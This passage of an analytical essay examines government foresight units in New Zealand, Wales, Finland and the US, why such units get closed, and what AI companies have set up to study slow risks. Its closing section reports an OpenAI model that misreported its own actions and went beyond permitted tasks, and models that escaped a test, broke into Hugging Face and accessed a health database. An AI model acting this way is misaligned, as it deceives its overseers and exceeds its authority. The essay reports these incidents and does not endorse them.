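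The briefings were supposed to be ready by June 2022, in time for parties to use them in their manifestos for the 2023 election. Nine did not arrive until 2023, partly because of Covid-19. DPMC (2023), a review by the prime minister's department, also found that committees had too little time to examine the briefings. Menzies and colleagues described most of the committees' reviews as perfunctory, found little sign that parties had used the briefings, and concluded that the effect on policy had been minimal. All three had advised on the scheme, and Boston had been involved in the consultations that led to it, so they had no obvious reason to disparage it.

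The tax department said it had found the process extremely useful and had enjoyed investigating long-term questions. Evaluations of foresight units usually find this kind of benefit, and making the work compulsory doesn't seem to change it much. But some officials found the process so frustrating that they were unlikely to volunteer again.

In a 2025 bill, the government proposed replacing departments' long-term briefings with a single one from the prime minister's department. The New Zealand Parliament (2025) received 94 submissions on the whole bill, which also changed rules on diversity and appointments. Of these, 68 opposed the bill and five supported it. David Wilson, the Clerk of the House, told MPs that committees would lose a regular chance to question departments about the long term. In RNZ's *MPs hear submissions on Public Service Bill* (2025), he accepts that the briefings needed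 better coordination but suggests keeping the departmental ones.

The government went ahead, and the New Zealand Parliament's *Public Service Amendment Act 2026* (2026) has been in force since 3 June. It requires the head of the prime minister's department to produce one briefing every three years, still independently of ministers. The department must consult the public on a draft and issue guidance on long-term thinking. Heads of departments also have a general responsibility to advise ministers on the long-term effects of policies, but they no longer have to publish their own briefings.

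This change will show how much the old duty achieved. RNZ's *The House* (2026) reports a reduction from 34 briefings to one. When an MP asked whether his agency would write a briefing without being required to, Sir Brian Roche, the Public Service Commissioner, said it would do the work anyway. If many departments are still publishing serious long-term work in 2029, the duty was mostly unnecessary. If they have stopped, the duty was at least producing documents, though Menzies and colleagues' findings suggest that losing them will change few decisions.

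### Wales and Finland

Wales has a stronger duty under its Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015, which requires public bodies to set long-term objectives and to balance present needs against future ones. An independent commissioner can review their work and make recommendations, which the bodies must follow unless they have a good reason not to. The commissioner can't block a decision or pay for an alternative.

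The best-known decision linked to the Act is the cancellation in June 2019 of a planned motorway around Newport. Sophie Howe, the commissioner at the time, had argued against the road, while a planning inspector had recommended building it. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it for two separate reasons: it would cost well over £1 billion, and it would damage protected wetlands. The Act and its commissioner probably made the environmental reason easier to defend. But the government had concluded that it couldn't afford the road, so the project would have been at risk even without them.

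In the same year a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use the Act to challenge a school's closure, which suggests that citizens can't easily enforce it. The Auditor General for Wales concluded in 2025 that the Act was influencing public bodies but had not produced the system-wide change its supporters intended. This is a better record than New Zealand's, perhaps because the Welsh duty applies to decisions as well as documents and public bodies have to answer the commissioner.

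Since the 1990s, Finland's government has reported on the future and parliament's Committee for the Future has responded. This gives MPs a regular occasion to discuss slow risks, and the committee has time to do so because it seldom handles ordinary bills. For the same reason, it has little involvement in the budget. It can criticise the government's report but can't insist on money for anything in it.

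The Sustainable Governance Indicators, a set of expert assessments of national governments, give Finland nine out of ten for its capacity for foresight. But the accompanying text describes the effect of the prime minister's foresight unit on ministries as unclear, and government planning as rigid and built around single expected futures. The government had also cut a research programme linked to the cabinet's plans to save money. A country can evidently score very well for having the right institutions even when its planners make limited use of them.

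Denmark also gets nine, though it gives less attention to multiple futures. Its finance ministry leads plans that usually look about ten years ahead, and the assessors think its public finances are sustainable despite an ageing population, which is true of few countries. One reason is a cross-party agreement from 2006 that ties the pension age to life expectancy, with a vote in parliament every five years. In May 2025 parliament voted to raise the age to 70 from 2040. The agreement is close to a real trigger point and has survived several governments. Politicians could still change it, since the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said in 2024 that her party would not support automatic increases for ever.

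### Why money still needs analysis

These arrangements may perform so differently because only some of them lower the level of risk at which a manager would act. In the water company model, the chief executive would spend £10 million on strengthening a main only if the probability of failure was above 26%. A New Zealand-style duty to publish a briefing does not change that threshold, but a legal standard for pipes, or a fund that someone else has already filled, lowers it.

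But a fund can also lead to waste. If strengthening the main costs the chief executive nothing, they will do it even when the probability of failure is 3%. At that probability the expected loss to society is only £5.8 million in today's money, less than the £10 million the work costs, so the money is wasted and some other pipe has to wait. Because the chief executive will act on almost anything once the fund is in place, whether the money does any good depends on the analysis.

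The Dutch experience supports this. The Dutch learned that more dikes needed strengthening and that the budget was €9 billion short because engineers inspected the dikes and people estimated how the climate and the sea would change. A fund alone would not have revealed these problems. Unlike with a typical foresight unit, somebody was already required to act on the findings.

A rule can also commit an organisation to the wrong threat. Britain's pandemic plan, for example, was mostly a plan for flu. The capital buffer is a good answer to a banking crisis like that of 2008, but much risky borrowing has since moved to firms it doesn't directly cover. Dutch law sets a deadline for dikes but not for fresh water, even though droughts are becoming more frequent. The six-yearly review may correct this if the reviewers are free to recommend spending less on something the law already protects.

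Legal duties and dedicated money can work without a separate foresight unit. The Financial Policy Committee has the Bank of England's economists, and the Delta Commissioner has staff and outside scientists. When one body already understands a risk and is responsible for it, analysts inside that body are probably better value than a general unit elsewhere in government. A general unit is more useful for risks that fall between departments, or for checking whether a fund set up in the last decade still addresses the right problem.

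Cases where a standing unit led to a law or a fund are harder to find. The Bank's powers came out of a financial crisis. In the Netherlands, a foresight exercise did come first, but Veerman's committee was temporary, and the government had asked it for a plan. The committee specified a commissioner, a source of money and an annual amount, which gave ministers definite proposals to put into law. A foresight unit could do the same for a slow risk it knows well by drafting the clause and costing the fund instead of repeating its warning.

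## Why do governments close foresight units?

A foresight unit that follows a 20-year risk will probably work under several leaders, any of whom may want to close it. Even if each leader is unlikely to do so, the chance of closure adds up over the 20 years. As an invented example, suppose a new leader arrives every five years and has a 20% chance of closing the unit. The unit then has a 41% chance of surviving four changes of leader. If each new leader has a 10% chance of closing it, its chance of survival is 66%.

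Companies, including OpenAI, also close such teams, but governments usually leave a better public record of their reasons. A government should be able to close a unit that does poor work, so a closure isn't necessarily a mistake.

### The Office of Net Assessment

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment opened in 1973 to assess how the balance of military power between the United States and rival countries was changing. Its studies looked 20 to 30 years ahead. Its founding director, Andrew Marshall, served 12 defence secretaries before leaving in January 2015, aged 93. The office had about a dozen staff and cost $10–20 million a year, according to *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Even the higher figure is about $1 in every $42,500 that the Pentagon spends.

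Marshall's best-known early argument was that the Soviet Union spent a much larger share of its national income on defence than the 6–8% the CIA estimated in the early 1970s. The CIA raised its estimate to 11–13% in 1976, but largely because it had new information about Soviet prices, so Marshall deserves only part of the credit. If defence spending was straining the Soviet economy that much, the United States could choose weapons that would be especially expensive for Moscow to counter. In 1986 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, made this approach, known as "competitive strategies", a theme of his department's planning. Most foresight units have weaker evidence that their work was used.

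The office also focused on China early. CNAS's *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), the opening of an essay by former staff member Andrew Krepinevich, says that most people in 1990s Washington expected China to become a responsible member of the international community. The office's analysts concluded that China intended to build the military means to overturn the American-led order. The office later championed Air-Sea Battle, a plan for a war with China that would begin with attacks on China's long-range radar. In 2011 the Pentagon set up a separate office to develop the idea, and in 2015 it dropped the name and folded the work into a broader plan.

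The office's ideas reached people who could act on them, but it is hard to find a budget that changed because of its warnings about China. For most of the 20 years after those warnings, the Pentagon was occupied with the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Star-Advertiser reports that the office's influence often depended on the defence secretary's priorities and personal relationship with its director. Donald Rumsfeld, for example, relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s.

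Much of the praise also comes from people with a connection to the office. Krepinevich went on to run the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a think tank that did a lot of research for the office. Thomas Mahnken, who now runs the think tank, criticised the closure too. Their judgement may be right, but outsiders can't easily check it because many of the office's studies were secret and some went to only one or two readers.

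### What the critics said

Some critics complained that the office focused on distant threats and neglected the wars the Pentagon was fighting. Studying distant threats is a foresight unit's job, but the complaint helps explain why a defence secretary in the middle of a war might have been willing to lose the office.

Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had a stronger case. The office had paid about $1 million for research by Stefan Halper, an academic and FBI informant who had met advisers to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the office had not kept adequate records of his work. The Federalist (2025), a conservative website that supported the closure, describes letters Grassley sent during 2020 asking about Halper's contracts and the office's financial controls.

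On 7 February 2025 Grassley wrote to the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* reports that Grassley questioned whether the Office of Net Assessment was still necessary and asked for details of the net assessments it had produced since 2007. The request was fair, because an office that spends most of its money on outside studies should be able to show that it still produces net assessments.

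### Closed, and perhaps reopened

Hegseth closed the office five weeks later, on 13 March. His memo moved its civilian staff to other jobs in the department, sent its military staff back to their services and cancelled its contracts. It also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with Hegseth's priorities.

Grassley said the closure would save over $20 million a year, which looks too high because the department kept the staff and still had to pay them. The Independent links the decision to Hegseth's wider search for budget cuts, but the sum was tiny and the Pentagon itself gave other reasons. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the next day a Pentagon social media account accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax", and concludes that politics was at least part of the motive. An opinion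 article in The Hill, *Eliminating the Pentagon’s think tank is a senseless mistake*, goes further and calls the decision "vendetta-driven".

The office seems to have returned in a reduced form, though public sources conflict. An encyclopedia entry, *Office of Net Assessment*, says Hegseth restored it with a smaller budget, citing an October 2025 Washington Post report with "restores, downgrades" in its headline. But as of August 2026, *Department of Defense Key Officials* (Historical Office, Office of the Secretary of War, 2026), the Pentagon's own list, still included the office and its director among abolished positions and did not mention a return.

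The budget offers a little more evidence. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) requests $3.3 million for a research line that HigherGov's *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis* identifies as the office's. (The Pentagon has used the name Department of War alongside its legal name since September 2025.) The research line received $3.5 million in 2026 and $2.9 million in 2025, and was never the office's whole budget. The Pentagon also requested money for it in June 2025, when the office was closed, so the line can evidently continue without the office.

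The most likely explanation is that a smaller office exists without a director who reports directly to the defence secretary. If so, it has lost much of its old access. According to Krepinevich's essay, the office used to send its findings directly to the Pentagon's leaders so that other officials could not block or dilute them.

### The Strategic Futures Group

Five months after the Pentagon closure, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, abolished a second American foresight unit. The Strategic Futures Group belonged to the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the US spy agencies. Every four years the group produced *Global Trends*, a public report on how the world might change over the next two decades.

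Gabbard's agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), explained the decision in a fact sheet. ODNI accused the group of neglecting its purpose and said that members of a "deep state" had used it to promote a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team reviewed a draft of the 2025 report and decided that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote a political agenda contrary to all of the president's national security priorities.

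The fact sheet quotes nothing from the draft and identifies no error in it, so a reader can't tell whether the analysis was bad or just unwelcome. The intelligence agencies' standards require analysts to work independently of political considerations, and a report on the next 20 years may well contradict a president's priorities without being biased. Publishing the draft with the reviewers' objections would have let readers judge the analysis for themselves.

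Critics of the wider cuts see them as punishment. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026), Julia Curlee, a CIA analyst for 20 years who also worked on intelligence in Trump's White House, called ODNI "a fat target to punish the 'deep state'". She was speaking about the agency as a whole, not the draft report. The same article reports that some former intelligence officials agree with Republicans that the agency had grown far beyond what Congress intended. A government could reasonably want a smaller agency, but that doesn't explain why it rejected the draft.

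Gabbard's plan relied on the National Intelligence Council to take over work from several of the centres she was cutting. By July 2026, about 20 of the council's people had left or lost their posts, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, and its head was on administrative leave. The National Counterterrorism Center, part of the same agency, was largely unaffected. A preference for urgent problems may explain part of the difference, since terrorism is urgent and somebody needs the centre's work every day. But the council had also written about Russian interference in American elections, so that preference can't explain all of the council's losses.

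### What *Global Trends* said about pandemics

Admirers of *Global Trends* often mention its good warnings about pandemics. The December 2004 edition said that some experts thought a new pandemic was only a matter of time, and that it could halt global travel and trade for a long time. The 2008 edition described a new, highly contagious respiratory illness that might emerge by 2025, perhaps in China, and named coronaviruses among the possible causes. The January 2017 edition included a scenario in which a 2023 pandemic sharply reduced travel.

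The 2008 description is close enough to Covid-19 that luck is a poor explanation, even though the reports covered so many dangers that some were bound to come true. The 2012 edition listed eight possible shocks, including a severe pandemic, the collapse of the euro and solar storms.

There is little sign that anyone acted because of these warnings. In November 2005, less than a year after the 2004 edition, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic flu. But bird flu was spreading in Asia, and Bush's advisers recall that he had read a history of the 1918 pandemic that summer and told them to make a plan. After the 2009 flu pandemic used up most of the national stockpile of N95 masks, the government did not replace them, and it was short of masks when Covid-19 arrived.

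*Global Trends* was well timed, because it came out around the start of each presidential term, but it did not name an official who should buy masks or estimate their cost. It was therefore in much the same position as Britain's analysis of chronic risks, though it was luckier in its predictions. Five years after Covid-19 began, Gabbard's fact sheet also announced cuts to ODNI's biosecurity centre, on the grounds that global health was well outside the agency's core mission. The cuts meant that ODNI would lose some of its capacity to follow a problem it had warned about.

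### Two older closures

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972 as its own source of long-range advice. The office studied what new technologies might do and how Congress could respond. Its board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and congressional committees requested most of its work. By 1995 it had about 140 permanent staff, cost about $22 million a year and had published more than 700 reports.

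Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they looked for savings in Congress's own budget first. Critics also said that the Office of Technology Assessment took too long to produce reports, often up to two years, and that other agencies could do the work. Some Republicans had distrusted the office since the 1980s, when it cast doubt on Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Amo Houghton, a Republican who valued the office, helped win a House vote to save it, but the Senate would not agree. Congress stopped funding the office, which closed in September 1995, but never repealed the law that created it.

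Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a small Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and gave it unusual powers. The commissioner, a retired judge called Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from public bodies, comment on bills and delay legislation by asking for time to prepare his opinion. Some members of the Knesset came to think he had too much power to interfere in their work, and others objected to the cost. His term ended in 2006. Shinui, the party of the commission's main sponsor, Tommy Lapid, lost all its seats in that year's election. The Knesset did not appoint a successor to Shoham, and it abolished the post in 2010.

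### Too few friends or too many enemies?

Governments may close a foresight unit because nobody needed it enough to defend it, or because it had enough influence to make enemies. Former staff tend to prefer the second explanation because it is more flattering to them.

| Unit | Most important user | Main complaint | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office of Net Assessment | The defence secretary | Waste, poor records and the Halper contracts | The defence secretary's memo |
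| Strategic Futures Group | Incoming presidents and the public | Political bias in a draft | The intelligence director's decision |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Congressional committees | Cost and slow reports | Congress stopped the money |
| Israel's commission | The Knesset | Interference with legislation, and cost | No successor, then repeal |

Israel's commission best fits the idea that foresight units make enemies when they have influence. Its opponents objected to a power it had, and they would have had much less reason to oppose a commissioner who only published reports.

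The idea fits the Office of Net Assessment less well. The office's enemies objected to whom it paid, and the people who closed it liked its views on China. The Strategic Futures Group seems to have offended Gabbard's team with a draft that hadn't yet influenced anyone. A unit can therefore make enemies without affecting decisions, so the anger of the people who close it is weak evidence that it influenced them.

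A shortage of users better explains why the units' opponents won. In 2013 the Office of Net Assessment survived an attempt to cut it after its supporters in Congress and the think tanks objected. In 2025 it again had defenders, including the Democratic senator Jack Reed, but the only user who could save it was the defence secretary, and he wanted it closed. The Office of Technology Assessment also had plenty of users, but many were Democratic committee chairs who lost their posts when the Republicans took over Congress, and the new chairs had not commissioned the work in progress.

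All four units got into trouble after an election brought in new leaders, as did Britain's Strategy Unit in 2010. New leaders inherit a unit they didn't ask for, which may have spent years advising their opponents. But the Office of Net Assessment had already survived seven changes of party in the White House, so a new government is more of an opportunity for a unit's critics than a cause of closure.

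The death or departure of a sponsor can be enough to close a foresight unit, even without opposition. The Pentagon's Force Transformation Office had only one director, Arthur Cebrowski. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the office as "rudderless" after he died in November 2005, and the Pentagon soon moved the office's staff into the policy department.

### What protects a unit, and what it costs

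The obvious way to protect a unit from closure is to require it by law, but its staff can still be cut. Hegseth could abolish the Office of Net Assessment by administrative action, but not the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, which Congress requires the department to have. In May 2025 he cut that office's staff instead, and Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year. The memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), singled out the office's "non-statutory functions".

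The testing office still has a director, but GAO (2026) found that its remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The office isn't a foresight unit, and its daily work makes a stronger case for keeping it than most foresight units have, but the law still protected its existence much better than its capacity. The Office of Technology Assessment was also backed by a law, but it still needed an annual budget.

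A law can't make leaders listen either. Two other Pentagon offices, which work on new military technology, have a legal right to report to the secretary or the deputy secretary. Ash Carter championed both when he held those jobs. Breaking Defense points out that Hegseth can't change these reporting lines, but he and his deputy are unlikely to be sympathetic if the offices use them. A legal mandate may leave a unit with a leader who didn't choose it, can't remove it and doesn't invite it to meetings.

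If five departments each pay for part of a unit and use its work, a hostile minister in one of them can't close it alone. Policy Horizons Canada has some of this protection because it answers to a committee, not to one politician. But a unit that has to please five departments will probably get more requests for short-term work, and it may tone down a finding that embarrasses one of them. Marshall could write bluntly for a single reader, which made his office useful to Rumsfeld, but relying on one reader also left the office without protection from Hegseth.

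Placing a foresight unit in parliament protects it from ministers but not from a new majority, which is what closed the American Office of Technology Assessment. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology has survived. It began in 1989 with outside funding, and Parliament made it permanent in 2001. It is small and mostly writes briefings of a few pages, so it costs little and many members can use its work. Perhaps the American office would have lasted longer if it had produced more short papers for ordinary members and fewer two-year studies for committee chairs. Parliamentary units, including Finland's Committee for the Future, are limited by their distance from budget decisions.

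Keeping good records would be an easier protection than any of these. When Grassley asked what the Office of Net Assessment had produced, a log of its warnings would have been a better answer than testimonials from former staff, though it might also have shown that the office deserved to close. The office could have kept secret entries in a classified version for senators with clearance.

A foresight unit is safest from closure when it offends nobody and asks for nothing expensive. Such a unit could last through ten governments without changing what any of them did about a slow-moving risk, so survival can't be the only aim. Some of the long-running units behind the practitioner guidance may have survived this way.

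## What have AI companies set up, and has it changed their decisions?

Foresight staff at AI companies are in much the same position as Exxon's climate scientists were. They study slow-moving risks that their employers are helping to create, and they know things about the product that outsiders don't, but the company could lose a lot of money by acting on what they find.

### Slow risks from AI

AI could put many people out of work over several years. People could come to depend on it for company, or for thinking they used to do themselves. The few companies and governments that control the best systems could gain a great deal of power over everyone else. The broadest worry is that people will gradually lose influence over the economy, politics and culture as AI does more of the work.

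*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this last risk doesn't require an AI system to rebel, or a sudden jump in what AI can do. It says economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because economies and governments need people. Pay for labour is about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending is about 70%, so companies depend on people both to make things and to buy them.

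If AI does most of the work, that need weakens. A government that gets its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to those that don't, and the winners can spend money influencing politics and public opinion, which makes the problem harder to correct. The country might look prosperous throughout. In the milder version of the argument, people live comfortably on investments or state benefits but have less and less say over what the economy produces.

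The argument is theoretical, and parts of it are open to challenge. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence. Millions of unemployed voters might well interrupt that progress. Overall employment figures also show little sign of the process. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, an economist at the AI company Anthropic, saw no significant effect on the American labour market, with unemployment at 4.2% in June 2026. However, the company cites early evidence of weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

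Many AI researchers were already worried about slow harms in late 2023, before the latest systems. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. More than half thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted about several possible developments, including worse inequality and authoritarian control of populations. The survey measured researchers' concern at the time, not how likely these developments are.

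### Why testing a model doesn't reveal them

Before releasing a model, a developer gives it tasks and watches what it does. These tests can show whether the model lies about its work or would help somebody make a weapon, but not what will happen when thousands of employers use it and its competitors to hire fewer graduates. Every model involved may do exactly what its users ask, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think it isn't enough to make individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions.

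Testing AI models one at a time could miss a large combined effect. Suppose six companies each release three models a year, and each model eliminates 0.2% of a country's original office jobs. If each company's test flags only models that eliminate more than 1%, every model passes. After four years, the companies have released 72 models, which together have eliminated 14.4% of those jobs.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) attributes gradual loss of control to the deep integration of many AI systems into society rather than to a single system or event. Much of the risk management would therefore have to happen after release, in how people use AI and how society supports those who lose their income. AI companies have limited authority over either.

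### OpenAI's changing arrangements

Until October 2024, OpenAI had a team called AGI Readiness, led by Miles Brundage. It advised on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI disbanded the team when Brundage left. He wanted more freedom to publish, and he wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready for AGI.

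By then OpenAI had created a Mission Alignment team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. *Platformer*'s "OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team" reports that the company broke up the team in early 2026, moved its seven employees elsewhere and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist.

It is unclear how much foresight work the team did. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* quotes OpenAI's description of it as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission and the impact of AI. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) describes a team formed to keep the company's models safe and trustworthy, though OpenAI called its closure a routine reorganisation. OpenAI has reason to play down the importance of a team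 it closed. But if its description is accurate, the team was closer to internal communications than to a foresight unit, and the company lost little foresight by closing it.

One Chinese press report, *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), says that Achiam lost the power to review new products before launch. Other accounts don't mention this power, and it would be surprising for the head of a support function to have it. If he did, the change was much more serious than OpenAI suggested.

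As chief futurist, Achiam planned to study how the world would change in response to AI. He spoke of "seeing around corners to figure out what can go wrong" and said he would work with Jason Pruet, a physicist at the company. The role was closer to foresight than the Mission Alignment team's work, but a futurist with one named collaborator falls short of a standing team.

Achiam left on 24 July 2026, less than six months after taking the post. According to 莊, who covered the departure for a Taiwanese financial news site, Achiam had worked with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, on government policy. Achiam said he had no particular reason for leaving and could also contribute to safe AI from outside. OpenAI had not named a successor when he announced his departure, and there has been no public sign of one since. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga*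 (2026) lists him among many senior people who left the company that year, including its head of ethics in August.

OpenAI has not published an example of a decision that any of these arrangements changed. The futurist had too little time for this to be strong evidence that his work was ineffective, and any advice he gave on government policy may yet have an effect. But somebody needs to follow a slow-moving risk for years, and in under two years OpenAI went from two teams to one post and then to a vacancy. The vacancy ended the work without OpenAI abolishing the post, much as happened when the Knesset failed to replace its commissioner for future generations.

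### The Anthropic Institute

In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up a larger and better-connected unit called the Anthropic Institute, which brought together three existing teams. The Frontier Red Team tests how dangerous models could be, Societal Impacts studies how people use them, and Economic Research tracks their effects on jobs. Anthropic said the Institute was also starting to forecast AI progress and study how powerful AI will affect the legal system.

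About 30 people worked at the Institute at launch, which is large for a foresight unit by most standards, but Anthropic as a whole had more than 5,000 employees by November (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Much of the Institute's work is about the present. Measuring what people use Claude for this month is valuable, but it only becomes foresight when somebody works out where the trend leads and what the company should do about it.

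The research agenda that Anthropic (2026) published in May covers many slow risks. One question is how people will become experts if AI does the junior work that used to train them. Another is whether people who defer to AI lose the ability to think critically, and a third is what happens to a society's beliefs when many of its members consult the same few models. Anthropic's economists also want to know whether AI companies could control how quickly AI spreads through each part of the economy, much as central banks use interest rates to control inflation.

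Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, leads the Institute, which gives it a powerful sponsor. The company says it developed the agenda with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board. It expects the Institute's work to become increasingly important to the trustees, but hasn't announced a formal reporting line or a rule that the Institute's warnings must reach them.

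Anthropic has more formal arrangements for catastrophic risks. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trustees must get regular briefings and can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that the board and the trustees must approve a report if the company's decision to proceed rests partly on how much extra risk its model would create. These rules tie a specific document to a specific decision, and no comparable rule is public for a finding that Claude is making people worse at their jobs.

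### Has the Institute changed anything?

Anthropic says the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes" and gives two examples of how it might. The company could publish data it would otherwise keep private, such as its regular index of how people use Claude at work. It could also change how it releases technology, as it did when analysis of cyber threats contributed to Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to a model that was very good at finding flaws in software.

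The second example is close to direct use, since it concerns who gets a model and when. But hacking is a fast risk, and the Frontier Red Team was already studying it before the Institute existed. In neither example did Anthropic change a model, a product or a release date because of research on jobs or dependence.

Zoë Hitzig, one of the Institute's first appointments, could help. She had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, and joined to connect the economics work with the training and development of models. Her role resembles that of the corporate foresight team that attended engineers' project reviews. If it works, economists' findings should eventually change how a version of Claude behaves.

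The Institute's economists seem able to disagree with the company's leaders. Fortune contrasts McCrory's findings with the views of chief executive Dario Amodei, who argued in June that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property" of the technology. It is encouraging that Anthropic published analysis that didn't support its chief executive's warning, but the analysis was also reassuring about the company's product, so publishing it was not a very hard test of independence.

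Discussing what would happen if the findings made the company look bad, Clark told Field in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* that the founders shared similar values about disclosure and that he and Amodei had agreed on the importance of transparency. An agreement between two founders is useful while both remain in charge, but it gives junior researchers less protection than a written right to publish.

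The same interview shows how urgent work could crowd out the Institute's research. Apart from what it uses to train its main models, Anthropic allocates computing power each week according to "what seems most important", with no fixed share for the Institute. Clark expected no conflicts, but weekly allocation tends to put off work that could be done just as well next month, such as a study of emotional dependence. Clark also said that research which helps businesses trust Anthropic makes safety a "profit center", so the Institute may justify its cost by giving the company legitimacy, whether or not it changes decisions.

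### Economic policy and a research fund

Anthropic has acted most visibly on job loss by proposing policies for governments. Its Economic Policy Framework, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), sets out responses to three levels of American unemployment. At about 5%, the government would fund training and expand investment accounts that give people a share in economic growth. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance and other temporary support. Above historical peaks, it would consider new taxes and lasting income support.

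These levels work partly as trigger points because they link a number that officials already publish to prepared responses. But the third level may be too high. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents an interactive model, built by the company's economists, of possible futures for the American economy. In its most extreme scenario, employment in jobs that mainly involve thinking falls by 21.5% from its mid-2026 level, and overall unemployment reaches 11.9%. Actual American unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020 and about 25% in 1933. An economy might therefore lose over a fifth of its office and professional jobs without ever reaching the third level.

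The model may also understate the damage. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model leaves out the fall in spending that would follow if many people lost their income. Anthropic recognises that unemployment is an incomplete measure and says governments should also watch wages, labour force participation and labour's share of national income, but it doesn't propose trigger levels for them.

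Governments would carry out almost all the responses. Anthropic says firms should choose the path that gives workers room to adapt, and that at around 10% unemployment it would support regulation to manage the pace of displacement. It does not promise to delay or change its own models at any level of unemployment, arguing that "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market".

In July Anthropic committed $200 million to outside research on policies like those in the framework. *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) says most projects will receive between $5 million and $30 million, so the money would pay for about seven to 40 projects. This is a substantial sum for a slow-moving risk, and a large trial of retraining or income support could show a government what works before it needs to act. But the money pays for more analysis while Anthropic's own plans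 remain the same, and a government could use the trials as a reason to wait for their results.

### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Other large developers have also kept slow social harms somewhat separate from their main safety work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact and none of them alone is at fault, so they include most of the slow risks described here. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. A technical paper can reasonably leave out problems that need changes to laws and institutions, but somebody else in the company has to work on them.

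Microsoft once had an "ethics and society" team that helped designers apply the company's principles to products. It had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in 2022. According to press reports, the team warned that an image-generation tool could harm artists' livelihoods, but here too the team had no power to make anyone respond, and Microsoft began testing the tool with the public without adopting the remedies it had suggested. Microsoft laid off the remaining staff in March 2023 but kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes rules for the whole company.

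### What a release gate can do

OpenAI has shown that a safety team can achieve much more when it has influence over a launch. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to launch the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

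OpenAI's tests had found that Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes failed to disclose its actions accurately and went beyond its permitted tasks. It was also better than earlier models at complex work, so OpenAI was giving up something valuable by shelving it. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the company planned to find out what had made the model's behaviour worse.

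This is a much clearer case of influence than any in the evaluations of public foresight units. The decision has a date, the earlier launch plan shows what would probably have happened otherwise, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, linked the decision to the test results. But OpenAI also had other reasons not to release a more deceptive model. In July its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another of its models had accessed an Australian health database. After these incidents, the release would have been embarrassing. Customers also dislike software that misreports its own work.

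Customers also waited only a few weeks longer for a new model, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Delaying a launch by a month or so to fix a fault is much easier than holding back a product for years because of what it might do to society.

OpenAI had moved its safety staff, who test its models, closer to such decisions only two months before. In the July reorganisation described in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), they began reporting to an executive responsible for both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The chief futurist left that same month, leaving the job of thinking about the longer term vacant.

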